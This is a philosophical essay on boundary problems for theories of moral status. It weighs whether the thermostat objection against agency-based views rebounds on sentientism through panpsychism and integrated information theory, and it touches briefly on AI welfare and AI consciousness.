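# Boundary problems for sentience-based views of moral status

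## Sentience, agency and the thermostat objection

To have moral status is to matter in moral decisions for one's own sake. On the ordinary view, a dog has moral status, so kicking it wrongs the dog itself, whereas smashing a cup wrongs at most the cup's owner. Philosophers also call moral status "moral standing" or "moral patienthood", and they call a being that has it a "moral patient".

The most popular view is that sentience, roughly the capacity to experience or feel, gives a being moral status. A rival view is that agency does, which covers having goals, desires or autonomy. Critics often dismiss the agency view as far too inclusive, since even a thermostat has a goal of sorts. Some philosophers reply that sentience-based views have the same problem, because some serious theories of consciousness imply that very simple things have experiences too. This is called the tu quoque ("you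 too") reply.

### Two meanings of "sentience"

"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness. A being is conscious when there is something it is like to be that being. This definition uses words no clearer than "consciousness" itself, and DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, thinks nobody can do better, because "experience", "awareness" and "subjectivity" are equally basic. Examples can still show what the word refers to, since we are conscious when awake or dreaming but not in dreamless sleep or under general anaesthesia.

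Some conscious states feel good or bad, and that felt goodness or badness is their valence. Pain has negative valence, and the pleasure of a hot bath has positive valence. Many experiences seem to have almost no valence, such as seeing a grey wall or noticing that seven is odd.

Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, finds that some writers use "sentience" for consciousness of any kind and others for the capacity to have experiences with valence. A few use it for responsiveness to stimuli, with or without experience, which would make a thermostat sentient by definition without settling whether it has moral status. The ambiguity goes back to Richard Ryder, the animal-rights activist who introduced the term "sentientism". He wrote in 1991 that he could equally have called his view "consciousism" if that word were not even more horrible, but in the same passage he described pleasure and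 pain as the two poles between which every sentient being swings.

Chalmers therefore splits sentientism into two theses:

- **Consciousness sentientism:** a being has moral status if and only if it has the capacity for consciousness of any kind.
- **Affective sentientism:** a being has moral status if and only if it has the capacity for experiences with valence.

Older texts call these broad and narrow sentientism. Both views base moral status on a capacity, so a patient under anaesthesia keeps her moral status even though she temporarily feels nothing.

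Affective sentientism goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, whose test in 1789 was "Can they suffer?" Peter Singer gave it its best-known modern form in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he argued that a being incapable of suffering or enjoyment has no interests. He therefore drew the boundary of moral concern at sentience, in the sense that requires valence.

DeGrazia argues that a car needs oil to run properly and a painting needs protection from vandals to stay beautiful, but neither has an interest in these things, because neither has any experience, pleasant or unpleasant, of what happens to it. DeGrazia extends the point to plants, which have biological needs but cannot care whether anyone meets them. Chalmers agrees that consciousness matters a great deal and leans towards consciousness sentientism, without thinking it obviously correct. He regards affective sentientism as close to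 obviously false, because it would deny moral status to "Vulcans", imaginary beings who think and perceive consciously but feel neither pleasure nor pain.

### Moral status without consciousness

An agency-based view holds that goals, desires or autonomy can give a being moral status without consciousness. Such a view can also accept that consciousness is enough on its own. In *Agential value*, Delon presents agency as a second, independent source of welfare and moral status, and names Shelly Kagan's *How to Count Animals* (2019) as the only earlier work he knows that explored the idea in any detail. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several recent authors who doubt that sentience is primary. One of them, Ladak, concluded in 2024 that AI systems with complex enough preferences and goals may have moral standing with or without consciousness.

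The simplest argument for an agency-based view starts from the desire-fulfilment theory of welfare, on which a life goes well to the extent that the one living it gets what they want. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, reconstructs the argument from Kagan and Gwen Bradford. Suppose that a satisfied desire is good for its bearer and that desires do not require consciousness. Then a being with no consciousness could have desires, and things could go better or worse for it depending on whether those desires were satisfied or frustrated. It would therefore be a welfare subject, and if welfare subjects have moral status, it would have moral status. The argument still applies if desire-fulfilment is only one of several goods that make up welfare.

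The second supposition needs more support than it first appears to. Someone who wants a holiday in the Seychelles still wants it when she isn't thinking about it, so a desire can exist without affecting experience. But she is a conscious person, and the thought can come back to her. Some philosophers, including John Searle, hold that a mental state must at least be capable of becoming conscious, or be suitably related to states that are. Mogensen considers the opposite view mainstream, and the argument depends on that view.

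Another way to resist is to accept that there are unconscious desires but deny that they make anything a welfare subject. Lee argues in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* that consciousness is what makes an entity capable of being better or worse off. A satisfied desire might then benefit a conscious being but nothing else. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, find this unmotivated. A sleeper whose desires come true overnight can say on waking that her life improved while she slept, so welfare can change without any change in experience. Lee can answer that the sleeper had the capacity for consciousness all along. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a being might have that capacity and never use it, and they think it odd to count such a being as a welfare subject because of experiences it never has. They prefer the simpler rule that whatever can possess something that is good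 for its possessor is a welfare subject.

One version of the agency-based view does not require a being to have welfare to have moral status. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen argues that there could be autonomous individuals to whom others owe respect even though nothing can make their lives go better or worse.

Kagan imagines a planet of robots known to lack all experience, where a scientist catches a small robot and prepares to cut it open while its mother begs him to stop. Kagan finds it obvious that cutting it open would be wrong, and concludes that agency suffices for moral status. He defines agency as having preferences about oneself that guide one's behaviour, and a preference as a disposition to act in ways one believes will bring something about.

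Mogensen agrees with the verdict but rejects the explanation. Corporations seem to have preferences in Kagan's sense, yet breaking one up arouses nothing like the same horror. He suspects that the robots' apparent emotions explain the horror in their case. His objection is that the criterion over-attributes moral status, because it counts corporations as moral patients when they plainly seem not to be. The most common objection to agency-based views concerns the thermostat, a much simpler system.

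### How a thermostat comes to have beliefs

A simple thermostat has a temperature sensor, a set point chosen by the householder, and a switch that controls the heating. If the set point is 20 °C, a typical thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls to 19 °C and off when it reaches 21 °C. Between those temperatures the heating stays as it was, which keeps the furnace from switching on and off too often.

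Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker's version of a widely held account of belief and desire. On this account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief, along with one's others, were true. Each definition refers to the other, so one has to fit beliefs and desires to a thing's behaviour together.

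A thermostat set to 20 degrees closes its switch at 19. If the room really is too cold, closing the switch tends to bring it back to 20. So the thermostat's state at 19 degrees plays the part of a belief that the room is too cold, and its setting plays the part of a desire for 20. This account of belief and desire is thin because it doesn't refer to experience or require a minimum level of complexity.

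John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, drew the conclusion openly. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) asks what makes one scheme for ascribing beliefs to a machine in a given state better than another. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible. They should change sensibly with the machine's state, for instance by arising from observation. If some of them express goals, the machine should generally do what it believes will achieve those goals. If two schemes explain the machine's behavior equally well, the one that ascribes fewer beliefs is better. This last rule keeps the method from ascribing beliefs too freely, since a stone that neither changes nor behaves gets none.

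By these standards, McCarthy's thermostat has three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal (that the room should be OK). It has no beliefs about the weather, the battle of Waterloo or its own beliefs, and it doesn't understand the concept "too cold".

McCarthy admitted that nobody needs the vocabulary of belief to understand a thermostat, and that he insisted it was legitimate partly to provoke people who thought it sloppy. He did find some use for it when the upstairs of his house overheated. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat had a false belief about the water. Neither did; the cause was a stuck valve. His reasons for ascribing beliefs all concern what people can know, predict and repair. He also preferred to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, so ascribing beliefs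 to a machine does not imply that it feels pain.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett arrived at the thermostat case differently, through a theory of belief. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) describes a strategy for predicting behaviour called the intentional stance. One treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. An intentional system is anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively, and for Dennett, being a believer is simply being such a system. The definition does not require consciousness. In a passage that Stephen Stich quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett counts some computers as intentional systems whether or not any computer can be conscious.

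Dennett applies the strategy to chess programs, clams, apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and, at a stretch, lightning looking for the best way to ground. He excludes the lectern in his lecture hall. Saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there predicts only that it will stay put, which everyone already knew. The thermostat is a slightly better candidate, though Dennett calls it about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention. He would grant it, "going along with the gag", perhaps half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. Even these are hardly about heat, since the same mechanism connected to other equipment could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

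Two further conditions could exclude the thermostat. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read Dennett as requiring that talk of beliefs explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would, and they use that requirement to exclude thermometers. A thermostat seems to fail it too, since engineers can predict its behaviour from its wiring. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, looks for unity in the behaviour that a desire is meant to explain. An animal seeks food in many different ways, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but "it wants food" ties them together. A thermostat always switches by the same mechanism, so "wants" has no varied cases to tie together. Both conditions are reasonable, but they add to Stalnaker's account of desire, and a philosopher who rests moral status on desire in his sense has not yet adopted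 either.

### The objection

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) notes that in a broad sense an agent is anything that senses its environment and responds, thermostats included. The thermostat objection turns that breadth against agency-based views:

1. If agency suffices for moral status, then everything that has agency has moral status.
2. Thin agency, the kind that consists in registering one's surroundings and acting so as to reach a goal, is everywhere, and thermostats have it.
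3. Thermostats do not have moral status.
4. So agency, at least of the thin kind, does not suffice for moral status.

The blogger jackmastermind illustrates the absurdity in *Complexity is a cop-out* by asking whether it is wrong to leave the windows open in winter because doing so frustrates the thermostat's preference, and hardly anyone thinks it is.

Premise 3 is extremely plausible, but the reason for accepting it matters. A sentientist who accepts it because thermostats feel nothing is assuming that feeling is what counts, which the agency theorist denies. The premise has force against the agency theorist only if she would judge that thermostats do not matter before consulting any theory. She probably would, since few judgements about moral status are firmer.

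The argument is popular but limited. It allows that agency may contribute to moral status in combination with something else, and it does not apply to views that require more than thin agency. Most agency theorists hold such views, requiring, for example, goals pursued through genuine beliefs and intentions. They then have to explain how much agency is enough, and Dennett's thermostat shows why that is hard. He imagines giving it an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also starts buying its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Dennett thinks that with enough of these improvements, the device has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. Some of the improvements would take substantial engineering, but it is hard to name one that would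 give moral status to a device that lacked it.

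## The tu quoque reply, premise by premise

An agency theorist who cannot say how much agency is enough may ask whether her critic can say any better which things are conscious. Philosophers disagree about that too, and some hold that experience reaches down to thermostats and well below them. Her reply runs as follows:

1. The thermostat objection counts against a criterion of moral status if a serious account of the property it names finds that property in a thermostat or in something simpler.
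2. Some serious accounts of consciousness find consciousness in thermostats or in simpler things.
3. Given such an account, consciousness sentientism gives those things moral status.
4. So the objection counts against both criteria or against neither.

The conclusion leaves the critic a choice, because she can give up premise 1. But her own objection depended on that premise. She took one account of desire, such as Stalnaker's, found that a thermostat fits it, and treated this as a problem for every view that bases moral status on agency.

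Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond similarly to the objection that their views would give welfare to corporations and to characters in novels. They say these are "not problems for us in particular", because they took their accounts of mental states and welfare from leading theories, and anyone else who accepts those theories faces the same problems. That answer works only against critics who share the theories. The tu quoque reply is more ambitious, since it addresses critics who think that consciousness alone matters.

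### What sentientism leaves open

Premise 3 seems true, because consciousness sentientism implies that a thermostat with even the slightest experience would be a moral patient. An affective sentientist can also require valence, but that is a different criterion.

However, the premise begins with "given such an account", and sentientism alone doesn't determine which things are conscious. Godfrey-Smith (2023) points out that anyone who accepts the principle still has to work out who is sentient, and that extending the answer to insects or plants, or limiting it to mammals, makes a great difference in practice. Panpsychism is the thesis that consciousness is fundamental and present throughout the physical world. Morozov likewise argues, in *The Normative Problem for Panpsychism*, that this thesis threatens to spread moral status everywhere only when combined with sentientism.

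Three claims conflict: consciousness suffices for moral status, everything is conscious, and some things lack moral status. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, note that if the last two are true, the first is false. A sentientist can keep the first and the last by rejecting panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find that an argument from illusionism also depends on a theory of consciousness. Illusionists hold that nothing is conscious in the relevant sense. If they are right, and something has moral status, then consciousness can't be necessary for moral status. Joshua Shepherd used illusionism in this way against consciousness-based views, and *Defending Sentientism* is partly a reply to him. A sentientist can avoid this conclusion too, by rejecting illusionism.

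But she needs a reason to reject it, and the moral absurdity of caring about thermostats is a strange reason. The Oxford blog post *Panpsychism and Moral Status* explains that panpsychism appeals to people partly because it avoids the question of why the world contains two radically different types of thing, physical and mental. If that is a good argument, it would be odd to answer that thermostats can't be conscious because we can't wrong them. What we owe to a thing seems to be poor evidence about whether it has experiences. The agency theorist is better placed, because her claim that a thermostat's thin sort of desire doesn't ground moral status is a moral claim, and moral judgements are the ordinary evidence for moral claims.

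### How many accounts are serious

Premise 2 requires only a few accounts that informed people defend with arguments, and such accounts exist. One comes from integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's causal structure exceeds that of its separated parts. *Integrated information theory* (2026) defends the theory, accepts that it implies a form of panpsychism, and replies that nearly every metaphysical position on consciousness looks implausible on close inspection.

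Many other accounts exclude the thermostat. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) estimates the probability that a system is conscious from 37 indicators, some behavioural, some computational and some at deeper levels. A thermostat has two of them, and only "with considerable charity", because its responses scale appropriately and it regulates itself in a loose sense. Its probability of being conscious comes out at 0.000. Someone optimistic about large language models, who grants them nearly all the behavioural indicators and most of the computational ones, gets a probability of 0.397.

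The thermostat's score is weaker evidence than it looks, because *From cacophony to hierarchy* also uses the thermostat to check the framework. If the thermostat had come out conscious, that would have counted against the method. This is reasonable, since most people are very confident that thermostats feel nothing, and that judgement isn't a moral one. But it means the sentientist uses the thermostat case to choose between theories of consciousness, so she can hardly object when an agency theorist uses it to choose between theories of agency.

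Some researchers distrust that use of the case. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) proposes a theory on which the effects of a conscious system's own activity must persist and change how it later tells things apart. An ordinary thermostat fails this test because its switching doesn't change how it will switch next time, and replacing it with an equivalent unit wouldn't interrupt any history. A bacterium or an engineered controller might pass. If one did, the theory would imply that it has a minimal kind of experience, and the paper accepts this. It argues that once we grant that a mind could be made of unfamiliar material, we can't treat a thing's unfamiliarity and simplicity as evidence that it feels nothing.

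### Whether agency theorists can reject thin theories too

Agency theorists can give the same reply as the sentientist. "Agency suffices for moral status" doesn't specify which things are agents, just as sentientism doesn't specify which things are conscious, and the thermostat qualifies only on a thin theory of agency. Few defenders of agency-based views want to include it. Delon starts from the assumption that cars and computers lack moral status, and his examples of exercising agency include planning, exploring and playing. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* sets aside the thermostat's kind of agency and describes three more demanding levels. An intentional agent sets and pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also endorse or reject its own attitudes, and a rational agent can ask whether those attitudes are justified and adopt principles of conduct.

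An agency theorist has a reply that a sentientist lacks. A sentientist who rejects panpsychism says that it is wrong about consciousness and keeps her criterion unchanged. An agency theorist may likewise say that Stalnaker is wrong about desire. But she may also grant that a thermostat has desires of a sort and deny that desires of that sort matter, which changes her criterion or at least makes it more precise. She can do this because "agency" covers a family of properties and she can pick the one she needs, though she has to justify her pick. The sentientist picked one property at the start and has to grant moral status to whatever turns out to have it. If thermostats really are conscious, she can't save consciousness sentientism by requiring a better kind of consciousness, since that would mean giving up the view.

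Premise 1 is itself too crude, because "both or neither" treats all serious accounts alike. Suppose somebody thinks the thin theory of desire has a 50 per cent chance of being correct and thermostats have a 2 per cent chance of being conscious. She has some reason to worry about both criteria, but much more reason to worry about the one that rests on desire.

Real philosophers may well be in a similar position. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that Timothy Schroeder, an opponent of the thin theory, calls it the "standard theory" of desire. Panpsychism has never had that standing among theories of consciousness. But they also quote Schwitzgebel's estimate that most philosophers of mind are probably representationalists about belief. On Jerry Fodor's version of that view, beliefs and desires are internal states that can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. They cause behaviour,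 and the everyday generalisations about belief and desire largely hold of them. A thermostat arguably fails the last condition. My belief that it is cold can lead me to fetch a jumper or cancel a picnic, depending on what else I want, whereas the thermostat's state at 19 degrees can only close a switch. An agency theorist who adopts Fodor's view therefore has a principled reason to exclude the thermostat.

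In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit says he thinks that dropping the consciousness requirement leads to worse results than keeping it. Health is plausibly one of the goods that make up welfare, and plants and bacteria can be more or less healthy, but he thinks it absurd to conclude that they have welfare. For Veit, such goods count only for a subject that can feel pleasure, pain or other feelings with valence. The example is a problem for anyone who counts health as a good for whatever has it, but not for someone who bases welfare on desires in Fodor's sense, which plants presumably lack. Veit's own view implies that bacteria lack welfare only if they feel nothing, so his comparison already relies on a theory of consciousness that excludes them.

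### Whether consciousness is real in a way that goals are not

A sentientist may think the comparison fails for a deeper reason. Either there is something it is like to be a thermostat or there isn't, however we find it convenient to describe thermostats. Goals seem different, because we can describe a river as trying to reach the sea, and if having a goal just means being describable in that way, there is no limit to what has goals. On this argument, panpsychism is at worst a mistake about which things have a real property, whereas there is no fact about which things are agents.

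This is a fair point against the view that anything we can describe as having goals really has them, but hardly anyone holds that view. Dennett, whose theory comes closest, still excluded the lectern because he required the description to help us predict behavior. On Fodor's view, beliefs and desires are real states with causes and effects, whether or not we describe anything as having them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add a condition that separates real agents from apparent ones. A marionette may behave just as a believer would, but it has no beliefs of its own because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini exclude corporations on the same ground. The condition doesn't seem to exclude the thermostat, since nobody is thinking about it each time it switches on or off, but it does show that agency theorists can treat the extent of agency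 as a matter of fact.

A property can also be real and still be everywhere. Mass is real, and thermostats, electrons and lecterns all have it. If consciousness is a real property with its own extent, it could extend through the whole universe, as panpsychists believe it does. The sentientist can fairly claim that she doesn't decide where her line falls. That may help against the charge that the line is arbitrary, but not against the charge that it is too wide.

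### What parity can establish

Philosophers call arguments of this shape "companions in guilt" arguments, and the best-known examples come from metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are about and whether any are true. Moral error theorists hold that there are no moral facts. Many of them argue that moral facts would be irreducibly normative, meaning that they would give us reasons in a way that no description of the natural world could capture, and that such facts are too strange to exist. Their opponents reply that reasons for belief seem irreducibly normative too. Fingerprints on a safe, for example, are a reason to believe that somebody touched it. *Moral and Epistemic Error Theory* (2018) uses the name "Parity Premise" for the claim that moral reasons and reasons for belief are alike in this respect. The opponents infer from this premise that if there are no irreducibly normative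 reasons, there are no reasons for belief either. Philosophers still disagree about whether this argument refutes the error theorist.

Parity shows only that if there are no moral reasons, there are no reasons for belief either. To defend morality, one has to add that there are reasons for belief. Then, as *Companions in guilt arguments* (2018) describes the strategy, the error theorist's argument proves too much and we should reject it. Rejecting it removes one argument against moral facts, but it doesn't show that there are any, and there may be other arguments against them.

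The tu quoque reply has the same limits. If all its premises are true, the thermostat objection defeats both sentientism and agency-based views or it defeats neither. A sentientist who wants to keep her view should therefore stop using the objection against agency-based views. But someone who thinks that only human beings matter can accept the parity and reject both views. And if both survive, the reply has only answered an objection, so the agency theorist still needs a positive argument for her view, such as the argument from desire-fulfilment.

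In *Companions in guilt*, Lillehammer (2019) distinguishes arguments by entailment from arguments by analogy. The tu quoque reply is an argument by analogy, because no fact about consciousness entails anything about agency. Its strength therefore depends on how similar the two criteria are.

In *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, Cowie finds a tension between the two main premises of the metaethical argument, and the tu quoque reply may face a similar one. To press the reply, the agency theorist has to make panpsychism or integrated information theory look credible. But the more credible they look, the harder it is for her to defend her own view by treating sentientism as a respectable companion, and she may end up with both views in trouble.

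### Four complaints about a boundary

People use "boundary problem" for several faults, and the reply concerns only one of them. A criterion is too wide if it includes things that plainly seem not to be moral patients, which is the thermostat objection. It is arbitrary if nobody can give a good reason for drawing the line there rather than somewhere nearby. It is vague if it has borderline cases, where there is no determinate fact about whether a thing meets it. Its line is undetectable if there is a fact but we have no way to find it out. Vagueness and undetectability are easy to confuse because both leave us without an answer, but complete information would resolve only undetectability.

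A criterion can fail one of these tests and pass another. Suppose we gave moral status to everything that weighs more than 50 kilograms. This rule would include boulders, and nobody could say why the threshold should be 50 and not 49, but it is very precise and anyone with scales could apply it. Now suppose we gave moral status to everything that has an immortal soul. This rule might have a deep rationale and no borderline cases, but we would have no idea how to check whether a dog satisfies it.

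Fixing one fault can also create another. *Integrated information theory* suggests that people uncomfortable with panpsychism could reserve the word "consciousness" for systems whose causal structure is complex enough, with contents at least minimally comparable to a waking human's, and call the rest "proto-conscious". It adds that this might ease worries about granting moral patienthood too widely. Fewer systems would certainly count as moral patients. But renaming the others would not change their properties, and someone would have to explain why moral status starts at that level of complexity and not a little below it.

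Agency faces a version of the vagueness complaint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a spectrum of behavioural complexity that runs from microbes and inanimate objects through earthworms, amphibians and dogs to adult humans, and they expect disagreement about the simple cases. A familiar worry about consciousness is that it is hard to detect. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) observes that if moral status depends on sentience, then uncertainty about whether an AI system is conscious is also uncertainty about whether it is a moral patient. Schwitzgebel's book *AI and Consciousness* argues that we won't have the answer before we have built thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is in dispute. Neither complaint depends on thermostats, so a sentientist or an agency theorist who lost the argument about width could still claim an advantage on vagueness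 or detection.

"Boundary problem" is also the name of a question in the philosophy of mind about where one conscious mind ends and another begins. The billions of neurons in a human head go with one point of view, and it is hard to say why there isn't one for each hemisphere, or a single one for two people deep in conversation. According to integrated information theory, each experience occupies a certain region of space and window of time, and the theory's exclusion axiom rules out overlap between distinct experiences. Such an answer bears on ethics, since two minds in one skull might be two moral patients. But someone could know how many minds there are and how far each extends without knowing which of them matter morally.

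## What panpsychism says about thermostats and other ordinary things

The tu quoque reply needs at least one serious account on which a thermostat, or something simpler, is conscious. The best-known case for a conscious thermostat comes from Chalmers, who explores the idea that experience goes with information in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). In his sense, a thing carries information whenever it can be in different states that affect what happens next, as a compact-disc player or a car engine can. If all information comes with experience, experience is nearly everywhere. One could avoid this conclusion by holding that only some kinds of information come with experience. Chalmers first asks whether the unrestricted idea is as crazy as it sounds, and he tests it on the thermostat because a thermostat is almost as simple as an information processor can be.

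### From people down to thermostats

Chalmers's thermostat has three states, which lead to heating, cooling or no action. If each state comes with an experience, the device has three experiences that differ from one another and have no further structure. We might picture them as all-black, all-white and all-grey visual fields, though he thinks even these are far too rich. The thermostat would have at most a bare flash of experience, without thought or self-awareness.

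To make this less strange, Chalmers starts with humans and works down to simpler systems. Few people doubt that dogs are conscious, and he suspects that those who doubt it of mice are confusing consciousness with self-consciousness. A mouse can tell many things apart by sight, and it is natural to suppose that these differences show up in its experience. Lizards, fish and slugs make fewer distinctions, but the same reasoning applies to them. If experience ended somewhere among these animals, while perception was still fairly complex, then either complex experience would give way to none in one step, or experience would fade faster than perception, leaving some animals with much poorer experience than their abilities suggest. Chalmers finds both options implausible, so he continues down through small neural networks. Before experience disappears altogether, he expects to find a simplest kind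 of experience, most naturally in a system with the simplest kind of perception, such as a thermostat.

Chalmers also argues against stopping points in general. It would be odd if a system with *n* elements could not be conscious but one with *n* + 1 elements could. "Bald" is a vague word, so we needn't say exactly when a man becomes bald. Chalmers doubts that consciousness can be vague in this way, though other philosophers disagree. If he is right, then as systems get simpler, either experience never stops or it stops at an exact point, and any such point looks arbitrary.

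In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd*, a response to a philosopher who had asked what it is like to be a neural network, Chalmers considers several features that experience might require and thermostats might lack. Requiring the ability to report experiences is too demanding, since dogs and cats can't report theirs. Requiring the ability to think about them seems too demanding as well, because we seem to experience the edges of our visual field without thinking about it. Complexity alone doesn't explain anything. Living things need it to adapt and reproduce, and someone who says that consciousness needs it too should explain why. In processes such as colour vision, the essential part seems to Chalmers to be telling things apart and using the result to control behaviour, which a thermostat also does.

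The argument gets weaker towards the bottom of the series. The worry about fish was that fairly rich perception might occur with little or no experience. But a thermostat has hardly any perception, so if experience stopped somewhere between the slug and the thermostat, there would be little mismatch between perception and experience. The failure to find an obvious ingredient also doesn't show that there isn't one, just as fires needed oxygen long before anyone knew about it.

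Chalmers says that the argument doesn't demonstrate that thermostats have experiences, and that he is "much more confident of naturalistic dualism" than of panpsychism. Naturalistic dualism is his view that experience is something beyond the physical, connected to it by laws of nature. He suspects that only some information comes with experience, though a thermostat's might still qualify. He also thinks it more likely than not that the key to a fundamental theory of consciousness lies elsewhere. He takes the idea seriously, which is enough for the tu quoque reply, but someone weighing probabilities shouldn't count him as believing that thermostats are conscious.

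### From physics to conscious particles

Many panpsychists rely on a different argument, which starts from particles. Philosophers call the resulting view Russellian panpsychism after Bertrand Russell, who published the central idea in 1927. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, the argument begins with a gap in physics. Physics describes how an electron repels other electrons, attracts positrons and exerts a gravitational pull, but not what an electron is in itself, apart from this behavior.

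Some philosophers think there is nothing more to describe, because an electron is just a set of dispositions to behave in certain ways. Their opponents reply that this leads to a regress. We know what flammability is because we know what burning is. If burning were only a disposition to produce something else, that thing only a disposition to produce a third, and so on without end, we would never find out what flammability is. So matter seems to need an intrinsic nature that physics leaves out.

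Unless our experiences belong to an immaterial soul, they are at least part of the intrinsic nature of the matter in our brains. That may be the only intrinsic nature we know anything about. The philosopher Philip Goff argues that the simplest hypothesis is that other matter has the same sort of nature. After all, the atoms in a brain are not special, and some of them were recently in food. If Goff is right, an electron has experiences of some extremely basic kind, so there is something it is like to be an electron, which makes it a subject.

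One attraction of this view is that it gives experience a role in causing behaviour. If my pain is the intrinsic nature of a brain state, it can make me pull my hand away without interfering with the physical causes. This is partly why Chalmers presents panpsychism as a synthesis of materialism and dualism in *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism* (2013).

The step from brains to all matter is doubtful, however. We know of experience only from working brains, and even there, most processing seems not to contribute to our experience. A panpsychist can reply that this processing contributes to experiences that aren't ours, but she has no independent evidence of that.

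Panprotopsychists also accept that matter has a hidden nature, but not that electrons are conscious. They hold that this nature consists of "protophenomenal" properties, which are not experiences but account for experience when they combine in the right way. They add that someone who knew all the protophenomenal properties of a brain could in principle deduce what it is like to have that brain. Without this requirement, most physicalists would count as panprotopsychists, since they also think experience depends on things that are not experiences.

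Coleman (2017), in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, defends a version of panprotopsychism called panqualityism. It holds that matter contains qualities such as those we encounter in seeing red or feeling pain, but that in most matter nobody experiences them. A quality becomes experienced when, for example, it plays the right role in an organism's thinking. On this view, an electron is not a subject, and a thermostat probably isn't one either. *Panpsychism and Cosmopsychism*, a thesis on these views, argues that panqualityism faces difficulties as serious as the ones it is meant to avoid. Other versions of panprotopsychism rely on properties that nobody has any positive idea of. Still, panprotopsychism lets the sentientist accept much of the Russellian argument without concluding that subjects are everywhere. Chalmers leaves open the possibility that thermostats have protophenomenal properties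 but no experiences.

### Why conscious particles may not make a conscious thermostat

Even if electrons are conscious, it doesn't follow that thermostats are. If all eleven players on a football team have headaches, the team itself doesn't also have one. Panpsychists usually claim only that fundamental things are conscious and that everything contains some of them, so they can consistently say that a rock has no experiences although its particles do.

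Even Chalmers's unrestricted idea about information treats rocks and thermostats differently. A rock carries information, for example when it expands and contracts, so there would be experiences associated with it. But we pick out a rock as an object, and no system inside it has a special claim to be the one whose experiences count as the rock's. Chalmers compares this to his own experiences, which take place in his office but don't belong to it. We pick out a thermostat as an information processor, so it is more natural to speak of the thermostat's experiences.

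The combination problem is the problem of explaining how small subjects could make up a larger one. Chalmers traces its most influential formulation to William James, who imagined packing a hundred feelings together as tightly as possible. Each would remain the feeling it was, without awareness of the others, and if a hundred-and-first feeling appeared that belonged to the whole group, it would be an entirely new fact. Goff sharpens the problem by asking us to conceive of a creature that is physically just like a human being and whose particles all have experiences, but which has no experience as a whole. If such a creature is possible, the experiences of our particles don't by themselves account for ours. This is awkward for panpsychists because they often reject physicalism on similar grounds, arguing that we can conceive of a body like ours with no experience at all.

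Some panpsychists respond that particles cause a human mind to arise as a further subject, or that they fuse into one. Either way, they need a rule for when this happens. Roelofs and Kuske (2024), in *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?*, survey the rules that panpsychists have adopted or could adopt:

- **Universalism:** every object, and every collection of objects, has some form of consciousness. Roelofs suggests an exception for collections whose parts don't interact at all.
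- **Living organisms only:** apart from fundamental things, only organisms are subjects. Freya Mathews, who defends a view of this kind, also includes the cosmos as a whole.
- **Maxima of integrated information:** a system is a subject if its integrated information is higher than that of its parts and of any larger system it belongs to.
- **Functional conditions:** a system is a subject if it works in a certain way, for instance by having a global workspace, which makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once.

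The table applies these rules to four familiar things. It covers only each thing as a whole, because the fundamental particles in all four are conscious under every rule.

| Rule | Thermostat | Rock | Plant | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Living organisms only | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maxima of integrated information | Depends on its structure | Probably not | No, but its cells may be | Yes, through its brain |
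| Global workspace | No | No | No | Probably |

Under the rule in the third row, a plant is probably not a subject, because its cells are likely to be more integrated than the whole plant. Hedda Hassel Mørch, whom Roelofs and Kuske quote, calls the plant "a society, not an individual". The same probably goes for a rock and its smaller parts. A thermostat may not be a subject either. If it consists of a few pieces of metal that affect one another only slightly, one of the pieces may be more integrated than the whole device, and then the device is not a subject. The rule is therefore stricter than Brette suggests in *Notes on consciousness*, which takes integrated information theory to ascribe consciousness to virtually anything, including a thermostat.

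So only universalism clearly makes the thermostat conscious. This doesn't defeat the tu quoque reply, since electrons are simpler than thermostats. A panpsychist who denies that the thermostat is a subject still believes that it contains trillions of trillions of subjects, though whether they matter morally is a further question.

### Choosing between the rules

None of the restrictive rules is easy for a panpsychist to defend. Roelofs and Buchanan (2018), in *Panpsychism, intuitions, and the great chain of being*, object that the rule about organisms includes bacteria and sea sponges. It also excludes every inorganic system, which implies that an android that behaved exactly as we do would feel nothing. The functional rules fit ordinary judgements better, but it is unclear why a panpsychist should adopt one. As Roelofs and Kuske explain, other theorists are looking for something special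 enough to bring consciousness into a world that had none. A panpsychist only needs a system to be unified enough to count as one thing.

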